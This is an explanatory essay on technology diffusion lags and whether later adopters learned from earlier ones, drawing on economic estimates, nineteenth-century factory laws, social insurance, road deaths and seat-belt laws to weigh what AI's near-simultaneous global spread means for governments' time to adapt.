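# Does the simultaneous worldwide spread of AI remove the time to adapt that earlier technologies allowed?

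## How technologies used to spread, and what a delay could give later adopters

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its first users to the people, firms and countries that adopt it later. For most of the past two centuries, technologies spread slowly between countries. Railways, electricity and cars were common in a few countries for decades before most of the world had them in any quantity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because most of an economy uses it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Even so, it took about half a century to reach the average country.

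A country that adopted a technology late could in principle benefit from the delay. Its government could see what the technology had done elsewhere and which laws had worked, and have its own laws ready in time. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or computer code on request, spread differently. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, it had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

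Whether later adopters learned from earlier ones affects how a government should use its limited staff and money. If they did, a ministry that could once wait and copy has to make up for losing that chance with its own research, rules written before the evidence is in, or a deliberate delay. If they mostly ignored what was happening abroad, they have lost little. Thirty years to watch other countries use AI would not have helped them either, because the problem is how governments respond to evidence, however fast the technology spreads.

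### Two ways of being late

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its arrival in a given country. For telephones, the lag ends when the country gets its first one, regardless of how many follow.

A country's usage lag for a technology is the number of years since the United States last used that technology as much as the country does now. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures this lag for ten technologies. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The method converts kilowatt-hours, tractors and telephones into years, so different technologies can be compared, and it needs a long historical record only for the United States.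 It doesn't work when a country uses a technology more than the United States does, as 32 of 145 countries did with mobile phones in 2002.

The adoption lag and the usage lag can differ widely. On the estimates described below, cars reached the average country 39 years after their invention. Yet in 1990, more than a century after that invention, 70 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per head than the United States had in 1908, when Ford sold the first Model T. Electricity shows the same pattern. In 1970, the countries that were more than 50 years behind generated too little to keep one 60-watt bulb lit per person. The usage lag often matters more than the adoption lag for law and policy, because crashes and exhaust fumes depend on how many cars there are and hardly at all on when the first one arrived.

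Economists also measure how intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for WIPO by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries. It estimates that the average intensity of use in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. For cars, the estimate works out to about 24 percent.

### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

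The older way of studying how technologies spread goes back to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 plotted the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. Such curves often look like a stretched S, because adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Plotting them requires surveys of individual farms or firms, which exist for few countries. National statistics often begin years after a technology arrives, so economists who use them have to infer the arrival date.

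Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead used national totals, such as the number of cars or the tonnage of steamships, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Plotted on a logarithmic scale and adjusted for national income, these totals rise steeply at first, and then the curve bends towards a steadier slope. In their model, the curve bends because the first few versions of a technology open up many uses, while later versions add little. The curve includes the logarithm of the number of years since the technology arrived. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by that number, so this part of the curve is ten times as steep after five years as after fifty. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the technology arrived there.

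An earlier draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimates when steam and motor merchant ships arrived in each country from the steepness of its tonnage curve, with a steeper curve implying a later arrival. The American curve is already rather flat when the records begin, which puts the arrival at 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's curve is steeper and gives 1868, Japan's is steeper still and gives 1901, and Nigeria's gives 1959. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina despite starting later, but the height of the curve does not affect the estimated date.

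Later work measured the height of the curves separately. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, observe that the curves for one technology have much the same shape in every country and differ mainly in position. A curve further to the right means a later arrival, and a lower curve means less intensity of use. For steam and motor ships, the horizontal gap between the United Kingdom and Indonesia is 131 years. For personal computers, the gap between the United States and Vietnam is only 11 years, but the vertical gap is larger than it was for the ships. Across the 25 technologies in the study, poor countries caught up in arrival dates but fell further behind in intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2017) confirm both trends in a later version of the paper.

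To estimate all this, the researchers first fit the common shape to countries with good records (the United States alone in Comin and Hobijn's case, with Britain and France added in the later work). They then impose that shape on everyone else and solve for each country's arrival date. Fink and colleagues followed the same procedure and added mobile networks, electric cars, wind and solar power. Some of their results:

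| Technology | Year the clock starts | Average adoption lag (years) | 10th to 90th percentile of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (spinning machinery) | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 9 to 91 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

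A lag below zero puts the arrival before the invention, which is simply estimation error.

The time technologies take to reach new countries was shrinking long before computers or post-war globalisation. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, a technology invented ten years after another takes 4.3 fewer years to reach countries on average, and the trend is almost the same before and after 1950. Generative AI continues this decline, which was already under way when the telegraph was new, though WIPO attributes its extreme speed specifically to the internet already being in place.

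### Weak spots in the estimates

Fink and colleagues obtained estimates they consider plausible and precise for only 57 percent of the country-and-technology pairs (1,275 of 2,233). They count an estimate as implausible if it dates a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before the technology was invented. The success rate varied widely, from 63 of 64 countries for personal computers to 60 of 121 for cars and 23 of 110 for 2G networks.

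Comin and Hobijn kept about two thirds of their estimates. They attributed the failure of the rest to noisy data, records that start too late, and curves that bend the wrong way, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. These failures are not random, and Comin and Hobijn warn that missing estimates for older technologies probably make poor countries appear to have adopted those technologies sooner than they did.

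Part of the drop from 14 years to 2 comes from the choice of starting dates. The count for 4G starts with a commercial launch in Norway, while the count for personal computers starts in 1973, eight years before the first IBM PC. The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The data also stop in 2023, so countries that get 4G later cannot raise the average. Comin and colleagues raised the same concern in 2006 about the small usage lags for mobile phones and the internet, which were then too new to have large gaps.

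One result in the WIPO paper seems to suggest that, contrary to the general trend, poor countries are starting to fall behind again in how soon new technologies arrive, but it is too weak to use. For technologies invented before 1990, adoption lags fell by 0.97 percent for each later year of invention in developing economies and by 0.57 percent in advanced ones. For those invented after 1990, lags fell faster in advanced economies, by 7.0 percent against 5.4 percent in developing ones. But the 7.0 percent figure rests on 12 observations, and its standard error is more than twice the difference between the two groups. Fink and colleagues advise caution about it, and WIPO's summary of the research describes converging lags for virtually all newer technologies.

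These problems don't change the order of magnitude. Nineteenth-century inventions took several decades to reach the average country, and recent digital ones took a few years. Finer distinctions are less certain. WIPO's report gives about 36 years for the car, while the working paper it draws on gives 39, and it is unclear whether 4G took two years or five.

### What a delay can supply

WIPO observes that potential users of a new technology often wait to see how it works out for early users. The government of a follower country is in a similar position, though usually not by choice, and it can gain four things from the wait.

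The simplest benefit of a delay is time to prepare, which helps even a country that learns nothing from abroad. A ministry can train inspectors, build roads or pass a law before the technology is common. With AI, a country could use the time for what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion, as opposed to changing which systems companies build or how they spread.

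Later adopters can see a technology's harm only after people in the leading country have used it long enough for the damage to appear, and someone has measured the damage and published the result. If a disease takes thirty years to develop, or a manufacturer keeps its findings private, a country that adopts the technology twenty years later can still have no evidence of the harm.

A delay can also give later adopters a tested rule to copy. A legislature may know that boilers explode without knowing which system of inspection prevents explosions. If another country has already legislated, it can copy the law that worked and leave out the clauses that failed. Political scientists use the term "policy learning" for a government changing its rules because of evidence about how rules worked elsewhere. Countries that receive a technology at the same time can still learn this way if one of them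 legislates first, though the others bear the harm while they wait.

Finally, a slow spread lets researchers measure a technology's effects by using people or places without it as a comparison group. While only some districts have a telephone exchange, for example, an economist can compare prices or wages in districts with and without one. Early adopters benefit from such a study as much as later adopters do. Once every district is connected, researchers can make this comparison only if someone deliberately withholds the technology.

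The leading region is usually the policy laboratory, since the experiment happens there first and its citizens bear the risk, while lagging regions learn from the results. People who hope for this kind of learning sometimes call the lagging regions laboratories instead. A lagging region can become one too if it tries a rule that the leader never tried. A bad rule does less damage there because few people are using the technology yet.

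The old delays went mostly to the governments least able to use them. Comin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.76 between a country's lag in using a technology and its lag in income per head, and countries that were late with one technology were generally late with the others. A poor state might have sixty years' notice of the motor car but hardly any engineers or inspectors to act on it. The delays also cost countries more income than the chance to study a technology's dangers was worth. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in the adoption of technologies account for at least 25 percent of the differences in income per head between countries.

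### How much of the delay was usable

The part of a delay that could help a follower is its geographic buffer: the time between harm appearing in a leader country and the technology becoming common at home. A rough yardstick for it starts from the adoption lag and takes off the years in which there was nothing yet to learn or to copy:

**usable delay = adoption lag − years for the harm to show − years for law to follow**

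Suppose it takes ten years in total for a technology's harm to become evident and for a country to pass a law based on that evidence. Cars, with an average lag of 39 years, would then leave a follower 29 years to prepare. Electricity would leave 39 years and personal computers four. The internet would reach the average country four years before anyone had both the evidence and the law, and 4G would reach it eight years before.

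The calculation gives a positive number for every technology in Fink and colleagues' list of 31 that starts before 1983, and a negative number for the four that start in 1983 or later (the internet, 2G, 3G and 4G). By this estimate, the average usable delay for new digital technologies had disappeared decades before ChatGPT. The ten-year figure is an assumption. With five years instead, the internet has a usable delay of one year. With thirty, which is reasonable for a slow-acting poison, the usable delay is nine years for cars and minus sixteen for personal computers.

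Countries also varied widely around these averages. With the ten-year allowance, a country at the 10th percentile for cars had 2 usable years, and one at the 90th had 56. For the internet, even the 90th percentile was minus 1.

The yardstick can both overstate and understate the time later adopters had to adapt. It overstates it because the adoption lag starts with the invention, but no harm can show until a leader is using the technology, which can also take years. The American lag for steamships was 25 years. It understates it by treating the day of arrival as the deadline, when most harms grow with use. If the first cars reached a country in 1920 but cars stayed rare until 1970, that country had another fifty years to adapt. For older technologies the understatement is probably larger, since the average usage lag for cars in 1990 was 66 years, well above the adoption lag. Mobile networks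 allow much less of this extra time, since Fink and colleagues find that coverage in developing economies is at or above the advanced-economy level for 2G and 4G and just below it for 3G.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the similar term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its becoming widely available, when defenders can prepare for its misuse. Unlike a geographic buffer, this delay doesn't depend on location, so the world could have an adaptation buffer of a year while no country had a geographic buffer.

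A count of years cannot show whether a delay helped anyone. For any particular technology, four questions come closer:

- How long was the delay, in arrival and in use?
- Was the harm visible from abroad while the delay lasted?
- Did followers act earlier in their own adoption than the leader had in its own?
- Could the harm cross borders?

On the third question, calendar dates mislead. If the United States had passed an electrical safety law in 1960 and Uruguay had passed one in 1990, Uruguay would have acted thirty years later by the calendar. But Uruguay's electricity use in 1990 was at the level the United States had reached in 1949, so it would have acted at a stage the United States had reached eleven years before passing its own law. This would not prove that Uruguay had learned from the United States, since a bad fire in Montevideo could also have led to the law. Evidence of learning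 has to come from the record of the debate or the text of the law.

Late adoption does not protect a country from harms that cross borders, so the question about borders can make the other three irrelevant. Car accidents happen only where there are cars, but a fraudulent telephone call or an attack on a computer network can reach a country where hardly anyone uses the technology behind it.

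## Factory laws: did later industrial countries learn from Britain?

Child labour in textile mills is an early case in which later industrial countries had both a long delay and Britain's experience to learn from. Machine spinning took more than a century to reach the average country, and Britain publicly debated what mill work did to children for decades of that time. The harm was confined to towns with mills, but yarn and cloth crossed borders, and fear of British competition affected what governments elsewhere were willing to do.

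### How Britain arrived at a law that worked

Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, on a bill from the industrialist Sir Robert Peel. It protected only apprentices, so it did not cover children whom mill owners hired directly from their parents. Even where the law applied, owners could mostly ignore it because Parliament had left enforcement to local magistrates.

Peel's second Act, in 1819, extended the law to all children in cotton mills, set a minimum age of nine, banned night work and limited the day to 12 hours. It still changed little because its provisions for inspection were weak, as Anderson notes in *Ideas in action*, a history of Prussia's child labour law. Parliament passed further Acts in 1825, 1829 and 1831, but nobody had the job of checking compliance, so owners went on obeying them or not as they chose.

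The Factory Act of 1833 created that job and limited children under 13 to nine hours of work a day. Four paid inspectors could enter any working mill when they liked, act as magistrates, and make regulations without going back to Parliament. But four men could not cover a whole industry, and their assistants had no right to enter a mill until Parliament granted it in 1844.

The Act of 1847 limited women and young people aged 13 to 18 to ten hours a day in textile mills. In practice this should have shortened the day for men too, since a mill could hardly run without the others. But the Act was badly drafted, and owners could spread the ten hours over a much longer day and work people in relays. An inspector visiting at six in the evening could not tell who had already worked ten hours. In 1850 Parliament shortened the period of the day in which those hours could be worked.

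By then, any foreign government could have taken from the British record four lessons that Britain had needed 48 years to learn. A factory law should cover every child, provide for paid inspectors, give the inspectors' staff the right to enter factories, and fix when the working day starts and ends.

### Prussia

The Prussian government knew fairly early about conditions in the country's factories. In 1824 the education minister, Karl von Altenstein, sent a questionnaire to ten industrial districts. The replies described night work by children as young as six and working days of 11 to 14 hours. But Vögele and Liczbińska report that the mayor of Ratingen, where the continent's first factory stood, answered that factory children were healthier than others.

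Altenstein proposed a factory law in 1825. The interior minister, Friedrich von Schuckmann, objected that it would hurt manufacturers who had to compete with the English, and said he wanted to wait for the results of Britain's 1819 Act. Late adopters are supposed to learn from earlier ones in this way, but hardly anyone was enforcing the 1819 Act, so Schuckmann could not learn from it what an enforced limit would cost a mill.

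Each minister concerned had to agree before a bill could go to the king, and Schuckmann also blocked a fuller plan of 1828, under which local commissions would have enforced the rules. The law finally came in 1839, after the governor of the Rhineland, Ernst von Bodelschwingh, began to support it. It barred children under nine from factories, mines and quarries, limited those under 16 to ten hours a day and required three years of schooling before they could start work. Anderson finds that the drafters took care not to go beyond Britain's 1833 Act. In the Rhineland provincial assembly's 1837 debate, one member had pointed out that the British had found their nine-hour limit too ambitious to enforce, and he wanted the Prussian law to allow exceptions. The final law allowed some exceptions and provided no oversight.

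Dieter Kastner, another historian of the law, views it more favourably. In *Child Labour in Germany*, a review of Kastner's book, O'Sullivan (2006) reports his view that Prussia enacted and enforced more extensive regulation than Britain had. The laws as written give some support to both readings. A Prussian ten-year-old could legally work an hour longer than a British one, but Prussia's ten-hour limit applied up to the age of 16 and extended well beyond textiles.

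Prussia's law seems to have deterred employers from using child labour even without inspectors. No national figures exist from before 1839, so child labour before and after the law can't be compared directly. But the neighbouring Kingdom of Saxony had the same machinery and no such law until 1861, which allows a rough comparison. In 1846 children made up 13.4 percent of spinning-mill workers in the kingdom and 5.1 percent in the adjoining Prussian province of Saxony. Across Prussia, the number of factory workers under 14 fell from 31,000 in 1846 to 22,000 in 1854 and to 12,600 in 1858. The fall was much faster after the government strengthened the law in the early 1850s. The two Saxonies may have differed in other ways, but the historian Wilfried Feldenkirchen, whose figures Anderson uses, concludes that the laws did deter employers.

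### France and Japan

French manufacturers had published evidence of children's long working hours well before their parliament acted. A report to the industrial society of Mulhouse in 1827 put the usual working day in spinning mills at 13 or 14 hours for both children and adults. The doctor Louis-René Villermé reported much the same in 1840, in a survey excerpted in *Les enfants et la fabrique au XIXe siècle*. The push for a law came from mill owners in Alsace. According to *Le problème du travail des enfants en Alsace au XIXe siècle*, one aim of the policy was fair competition, and a national rule would bind an owner's rivals as well.

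France's *Loi du 22 mars 1841* covered factories with mechanical power or continuous fires, and any workshop with more than twenty workers. It set a minimum age of eight and limited children up to the age of 12 to eight hours a day, a stricter limit than Britain's or Prussia's. It did not create a paid inspectorate. Six years later Charles Dupin, reporting on a bill to amend the law, told his fellow legislators that the law had been failing ever since it passed. *Organisation de l'inspection des fabriques en France* records that he considered a new inspectorate the most important part of the bill.

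France went without salaried inspectors for another 26 years after the monarchy fell in 1848. Lack of a model cannot explain the delay. In 1869 a society for the protection of apprentices and factory children helped publish a study in Paris devoted entirely to the English system, Sriber's *L'inspection du travail des enfants et des femmes dans les manufactures anglaises*. The *Loi du 19 mai 1874* raised the general minimum age to 12, with exceptions from the age of ten, and provided about fifteen salaried inspectors. Lemercier (2006) describes how they worked alongside commissions of volunteers.

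Japan had the longest warning of the three. Its government recognized in 1881 that it needed a factory law, according to Kim in *The Factory Act of the Nanjing Nationalist Government of China*. That was two years before the country's first large cotton mill opened in Osaka. Officials had a draft by 1887 and rewrote it several times as employers stubbornly opposed it. Taira (1970) writes in *Factory Legislation and Management Modernization during Japan's Industrialization, 1886–1916* that businessmen facing a labour shortage longed for the obedient workforce of the past. They also argued that Japan's family-like relations between master and worker made Western-style laws unnecessary.

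Some officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with the West. Dore (1969), in *The Modernizer as a Special Case*, quotes Shimura Gentarō, who had been responsible for the government's 1896 proposals. Shimura wanted the law to preserve those family-like relations in big factories, to prevent the antagonism that leads to strikes. To that end, he defended measures that included penalties for luring away another firm's registered workers, which would have helped employers at least as much as workers. Those clauses were left out of the Act.

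The Seiyukai, the strongest party in Japan's parliament, opposed the factory bill because of the burden on industry until the prime minister, Katsura Tarō, reached an agreement with the party, the New Zealand Times reported in *Japanese Factory Laws* (1911). The Act passed that year and took effect in 1916. It limited women and children under 15 to 12 hours a day. The Stratford Evening Post's *Slavery in Japan* (1911) reported that 15 or 16 hours had been usual. By July 1929 cotton workers were on shifts of eight and a half hours, the British labour minister told parliament (Hansard, 1930). The legal maximum for women and boys under 16 was by then 11 hours, but single-shift spinning mills could work them for 12 until August 1931.

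| Law | Mechanisation when it passed | Foreign experience in the debate | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1839 | Early take-off, mostly in the Rhineland | Britain's Acts of 1819 and 1833, both cited as reasons for caution | No inspectors in the law, but fewer child workers than in Saxony |
| France, 1841 | Powered cotton and wool mills, notably in Alsace | English inspection well known by 1869 at the latest | Failing by 1847; about fifteen salaried inspectors from 1874 |
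| Japan, 1911 | Large cotton mills for almost thirty years | Western factories and laws in general | In force from 1916, with exemptions until 1931 |

Whether these countries acted earlier in their industrial development than Britain had depends on the measure. Prussia took over fifty years to get from its first factory, the Ratingen mill of the 1780s, to its first factory law, while Britain took about three decades to get from its first cotton mills to the Act of 1802. Measured by the size of industry, however, Prussia acted earlier. When it legislated in 1839, its industry was far smaller than Britain's had been in 1833, and most of its factories had yet to open. This is at least consistent with Prussia having learned from Britain.

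### The same pattern in social insurance

Factory laws offer only a handful of cases. Collier and Messick (1975), in *Prerequisites Versus Diffusion*, looked for a similar pattern in social insurance, state programmes that replace income lost to injury, sickness, old age or unemployment. They recorded the year in which each of 59 countries adopted its first such programme. They left out 65 others that had not controlled their own domestic policy at the time, because a colonial power may have imposed the programme. They then estimated how developed each country was in that year from the share of workers in agriculture, the share in industry and, for 36 countries, income per head.

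Countries adopted these programmes at very different levels of development, which suggests that industrialisation alone did not bring them about. The share of workers in agriculture at adoption ranged from 9 percent in the United Kingdom to 91 percent in Saudi Arabia. Later adopters were generally much less developed when they acted. The correlation between the year of adoption and the agricultural share was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When development was measured by income, the link was weaker, at 0.35.

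Germany adopted the first social security programme in 1883, and up to 1901 each new adopter tended to be more industrial than the one before. Britain, the most advanced country in Europe, waited until 1897. One explanation Collier and Messick discuss is that belief in self-reliance, and the business class that shared it, had more power in the countries that industrialised first. From 1908 to 1922 programmes spread mostly by region, reaching rich and poor neighbours at about the same time. They began to spread fairly steadily from richer countries to poorer ones only after 1922.

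Policy learning would produce the overall pattern, because a government that has seen insurance work in Germany has less reason to wait until its own factories are full of injured workers. But a government that copies Germany because insurance looks modern would also act early, without asking whether it works. Collier and Messick mostly suggest motives like this, which don't depend on evidence that insurance works. They suggest that leaders wanted the visible signs of a modern state, that insurance could weaken trade unions, and that contributions gave governments a pool of cheap capital because they come in years before most pensions are paid. Countries may also not have influenced each other. Braun and Gilardi (2006) point out that governments deciding independently can produce what looks like a spreading policy.

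The text of a law can help separate these explanations, because a government that has learned from another country keeps what worked there and fixes what failed. By that standard Prussia and France did poorly. The clearest lesson of Britain's first three decades of factory laws was that age and hour limits needed paid inspectors. Britain had employed such inspectors for six years when Prussia passed its law and for eight when France did, yet both countries adopted British-style limits without the inspectors.

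Later industrial countries eventually did better. According to the English introduction to von Plener's history of factory legislation, other countries had adopted Britain's principles and gone far beyond it in applying them. The introduction cites a North German law of 1869 that barred all children under 12 from factories.

### Not knowing and not acting

The dates suggest that later industrial countries were not slow to act simply because they needed more time to absorb the British evidence. Prussia's ministers had the results of their own survey 14 years before the law. Dupin told French legislators what was wrong 27 years before they fixed it, and Japan's government recognized the need for a law 35 years before one was in force.

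Watching another country can help a government that would act if it had the evidence, but another decade of reports from abroad may change nothing if the government already has the evidence and lacks the will to act. It looks as if Schuckmann waited because he lacked evidence, but Anderson treats the wait as a delaying tactic. Schuckmann also argued at the time from competition, and that argument did not depend on how the 1819 Act turned out.

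Belgium industrialised before the rest of the continent but, by Anderson's list, passed its child labour law in 1884, two years after Russia. An earlier attempt to restrict child labour, at about the same time as in Prussia and France, had failed for lack of political allies. In 1862 local councillors and industrialists from Marchienne-au-Pont, a coal-mining area, asked parliament for a minimum age and limits on children's hours. The committee that examined their request noted in the Chambre des Représentants' *Pétition relative au travail des enfants dans les manufactures* that the question had often occupied the government and legislature. Similarly, the United States government published a 2,749-page study of European workers' insurance in 1911 but had no national programme until 1936, though most states had insured workers against injury by 1920.

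Some parents, as well as employers, resisted factory laws. In the Rhineland town of Sieg, parents demonstrated outside the mayor's house against the 1839 law because their families needed the wages. Knowing more about Britain's experience would not have overcome that objection.

Some resistance falls between ignorance and unwillingness. Japanese employers accepted the facts about Lancashire but denied that they applied to Japan. A foreign example can never fully settle that question, since no two countries are alike. Time may have helped in another way. Taira argues that the long debate and the rise of a younger generation of entrepreneurs converted Japanese business to modern management.

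Going second also made it easier for Prussia to compete with Britain while regulating its mills. According to O'Sullivan's account of Kastner, most liberal politicians in Prussia refused to act before 1833 because they feared falling behind Britain, the world's most industrial nation. Once Britain had restricted its own mills, Prussia could go about as far without giving British manufacturers an advantage. Whether the British law had improved children's health hardly mattered for this purpose, as long as British mills had to obey it.

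## Cars and leaded petrol: decades of warning, unevenly used

Historians still disagree about how much Prussia learned from Britain's factory laws, partly because the figures are poor. The data on cars are much better. Dozens of governments have recorded road deaths and vehicle registrations for decades, so researchers can check whether countries that motorised late did better than the early ones had at the same stage. The late countries had plenty of time to learn, since cars took 39 years to reach the average country and decades more to become common there.

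Cars also brought two harms, fatal crashes and lead pollution, and the crashes were easier to see from abroad. A fatal crash is obvious, and the police usually record it. The lead that refiners added to petrol from the 1920s did its damage slowly, partly by harming children's brains, and a doctor could not tell from examining one child that petrol was the cause.

### Smeed's relation

The British statistician Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries. The more vehicles a country had per person, the fewer people died per vehicle. *Accidents in Urban Areas*, a post on a transport mailing list, gives the formula, which fitted 20 countries:

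**D/N = 0.0003 ÷ (N/P)^(2/3)**

D is the number of road deaths in a year, N the number of registered motor vehicles and P the population. Take a country of one million people with 8,000 vehicles, or 0.008 per person. Raising 0.008 to the power of two thirds gives 0.04, and 0.0003 divided by 0.04 is 0.0075. The formula therefore predicts 75 deaths per 10,000 vehicles, or 60 deaths a year. If the country later has eight times as many vehicles, 64,000, the formula predicts about a quarter as many deaths per 10,000 vehicles, roughly 19, but twice as many deaths in total, 120 a year.

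Smeed's formula contains no date, so it predicts 120 deaths whether the country gets its 64,000 vehicles in 1930 or in 1990. If that is right, a country gains nothing by starting late and has to learn road safety from its own crashes. If countries that adopt cars later do learn from those that adopted them earlier, their death rates should be lower than the formula predicts.

On Smeed's formula, deaths per person keep rising for as long as the number of vehicles does. In rich countries they began to fall in the 1960s and 1970s, so Koren and Borsos (2013), in *From Increasing to Decreasing Fatality Figures*, use a formula that can turn downwards:

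**D/P = a × (N/P) × e^(−b × N/P)**

Researchers estimate a and b for each country, and e is the constant 2.718. At first, deaths per person rise with the number of vehicles. The last part of the formula represents better roads, cars, emergency services and policing, which gradually outweigh the growth in traffic. The death rate peaks when N/P equals 1/b. *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2016) estimates b at 5.66 for Belgium, which puts the peak at 0.177 vehicles per person, with 33.4 deaths a year per 100,000 people. A country that had learned from Belgium should have a lower peak, or reach it with fewer vehicles per person.

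### Deaths and income

Countries at the same stage can also be compared by income. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, used data from 88 countries for 1963 to 1999. They found that road deaths per person rise with income up to about $8,600 a head (in 1985 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries) and then fall. Belgium, Britain and Austria reached roughly that income in the early 1970s, and South Korea in 1994. The turning point comes when deaths per vehicle begin to fall faster than the number of vehicles grows.

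The turning point drops to $6,100 if the model assumes the same trend over time in every region. Kopits and Cropper put more weight on the higher figure because the regional trends clearly differed. At a given level of income, the death rate fell by about 1.5 percent a year in high-income countries, but rose by about 1 percent a year in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa and by about 2 percent a year in India. If the late countries had been learning enough from the leaders, their death rates should have fallen too.

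The estimates for vehicles help explain why it didn't. At a given income, deaths per vehicle in India fell by about 5 percent a year, roughly as fast as in the rich countries. Learning from abroad would produce such a fall, but vehicles per person rose by almost 8 percent a year, which more than cancelled the gain. Part of that growth came from motorcycles, which Kopits and Cropper count as vehicles and which give their riders very little protection. Better record-keeping could also account for some of the rise in recorded deaths.

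### Did late countries have lower peaks?

Koren and Borsos list the year in which each country's death rate was highest. These averages come from their figures for individual countries:

| Countries | Years of the peaks | Average peak (deaths per 100,000 people) | Average vehicles per person at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, early (11 countries, including Britain, France and Germany) | 1964–72 | 24.0 | 0.20 |
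| Europe, late (10 countries, including Spain, Greece and Poland) | 1980–98 | 23.3 | 0.20 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 1970–73 | 28.7 | 0.48 |
| Thailand, Malaysia, South Korea | 1995–96 | 28.4 | 0.33 |

The Asian vehicle figures include motorcycles, while the others count only cars. Allowing for that, the late countries look much like the early ones. Koren and Borsos conclude that neither the date nor the number of cars affected how high European death rates peaked. They expect any country whose death rate is still rising to reach at least 15 deaths per 100,000, and more probably 20.

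Countries whose death rates peaked in the same year could differ far more than the early and late groups did. Norway and Austria both peaked in 1970, at 14.5 and 33.0 deaths per 100,000 respectively. Austrian officials already had a better example in Norway and didn't need to wait twenty years for one.

The dates of the peaks are harder to reconcile with the idea that each country learns only from its own crashes. The death rate peaked between 1970 and 1973 in 14 of the countries that Koren and Borsos list. Austria had 0.16 cars per person at the time and the United States had 0.59, so by that reasoning Austria's death rate should have peaked many years later. The dates may be coarse, since many fall exactly on 1970 or 1990. But the closeness of the peaks at such different levels of car ownership suggests that governments and car makers were taking up the same ideas at the same time. Countries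 with few cars could benefit from those ideas without first seeing them work in the United States.

Countries that adopted cars late do seem to have recovered faster after road deaths peaked. The countries that joined the European Union from 2004 reached 0.2 cars per person 15 to 25 years after the older members, but were only 5 to 10 years behind in road safety. Koren and Borsos credit the free movement of goods, shared experience and road design, and changing attitudes. Trade can bring some of this improvement without any policy learning. A Pole who bought a new car in 1995 got that year's safety engineering, whatever the Polish government had learned. Catching up is less widespread outside Europe. *The relationship between income level and road traffic deaths* finds that between 1994 and 2020, road deaths converged on the average in 62 percent of 34 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly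 rich countries.

China's peak in road deaths appears low, but this is weak evidence that the country benefited from starting late. Police figures give a fitted peak of 11.5 deaths per 100,000 people in 2002, with only 0.061 vehicles per person, but the police seem to miss about half the deaths. Health department figures, which come from death certificates, give a peak of 17.5 in 2012, with 0.174 vehicles per person. Even that higher peak is lower than in 11 of the 13 other countries that Huang and colleagues studied, but the data stop in 2013, a year after the supposed peak. Huang and colleagues also trusted the health figures partly because they resembled other countries' figures, so they can't be used as an independent test of whether China followed the usual path.

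The best evidence on countries that adopted cars late is more recent. Kopits and Cropper projected that if past policies continued, the world's road deaths would rise by about a quarter between 2010 and 2020, entirely because of developing countries. Instead, the death rate per person fell by 21 percent between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) announcement *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). A later version, reproduced in iRAP's *WHO new data*, puts the fall in the number of deaths at 9 percent, to 1.16 million in 2025. The projection and the WHO figures start from different estimates, so only the direction of change is comparable.

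Rich countries have only about a tenth of the world's road deaths, so much of the fall must have happened elsewhere. The fall was very uneven. Paul (2026), in *Global road deaths fall 21%, but South-East Asia sees just 2% decline*, reports a decline of just 2 percent in the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India.

### How compulsory seat belts spread

Seat-belt laws let us follow a single rule from country to country. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a belt compulsory on 22 December 1970, before any other government in the Western world. Joubert (1979) describes much opposition to the proposal. Road deaths then fell from 1,061 in 1970 to 923 in 1971, according to the Victorian Transport Accident Commission's *40 years of seatbelts saving lives in Victoria*. Joubert estimates that the law cut deaths by about 30 percent and injuries by about 45 percent, compared with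 what earlier trends would have produced.

The other Australian states passed their own laws within 14 months, and by 1977 about 90 percent of people wore seat belts, according to *Reduction in road fatalities and injuries after legislation* (1979). New Zealand followed in 1972, Britain in 1983, the United States from 1984 and Thailand in the 1990s, according to Berthon's *Australia Post reminds us of the importance of the trusty seat belt*.

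The United States had more cars per person than any other country on Koren and Borsos's list, yet it began to require seat belts 14 years after Victoria. Victoria's neighbours, which had similar legal systems and traffic, copied it fastest. They didn't need decades of results, because Victoria's road deaths fell within a year.

Thailand acted much later than Victoria, but at an earlier stage of motorisation. It had 0.24 vehicles per person in 1995, counting motorcycles, while Australia already had 0.38 cars per person in 1970. This is what successful policy learning should look like, but Thai road deaths still reached 28.1 per 100,000 people, close to Australia's peak of 30.4.

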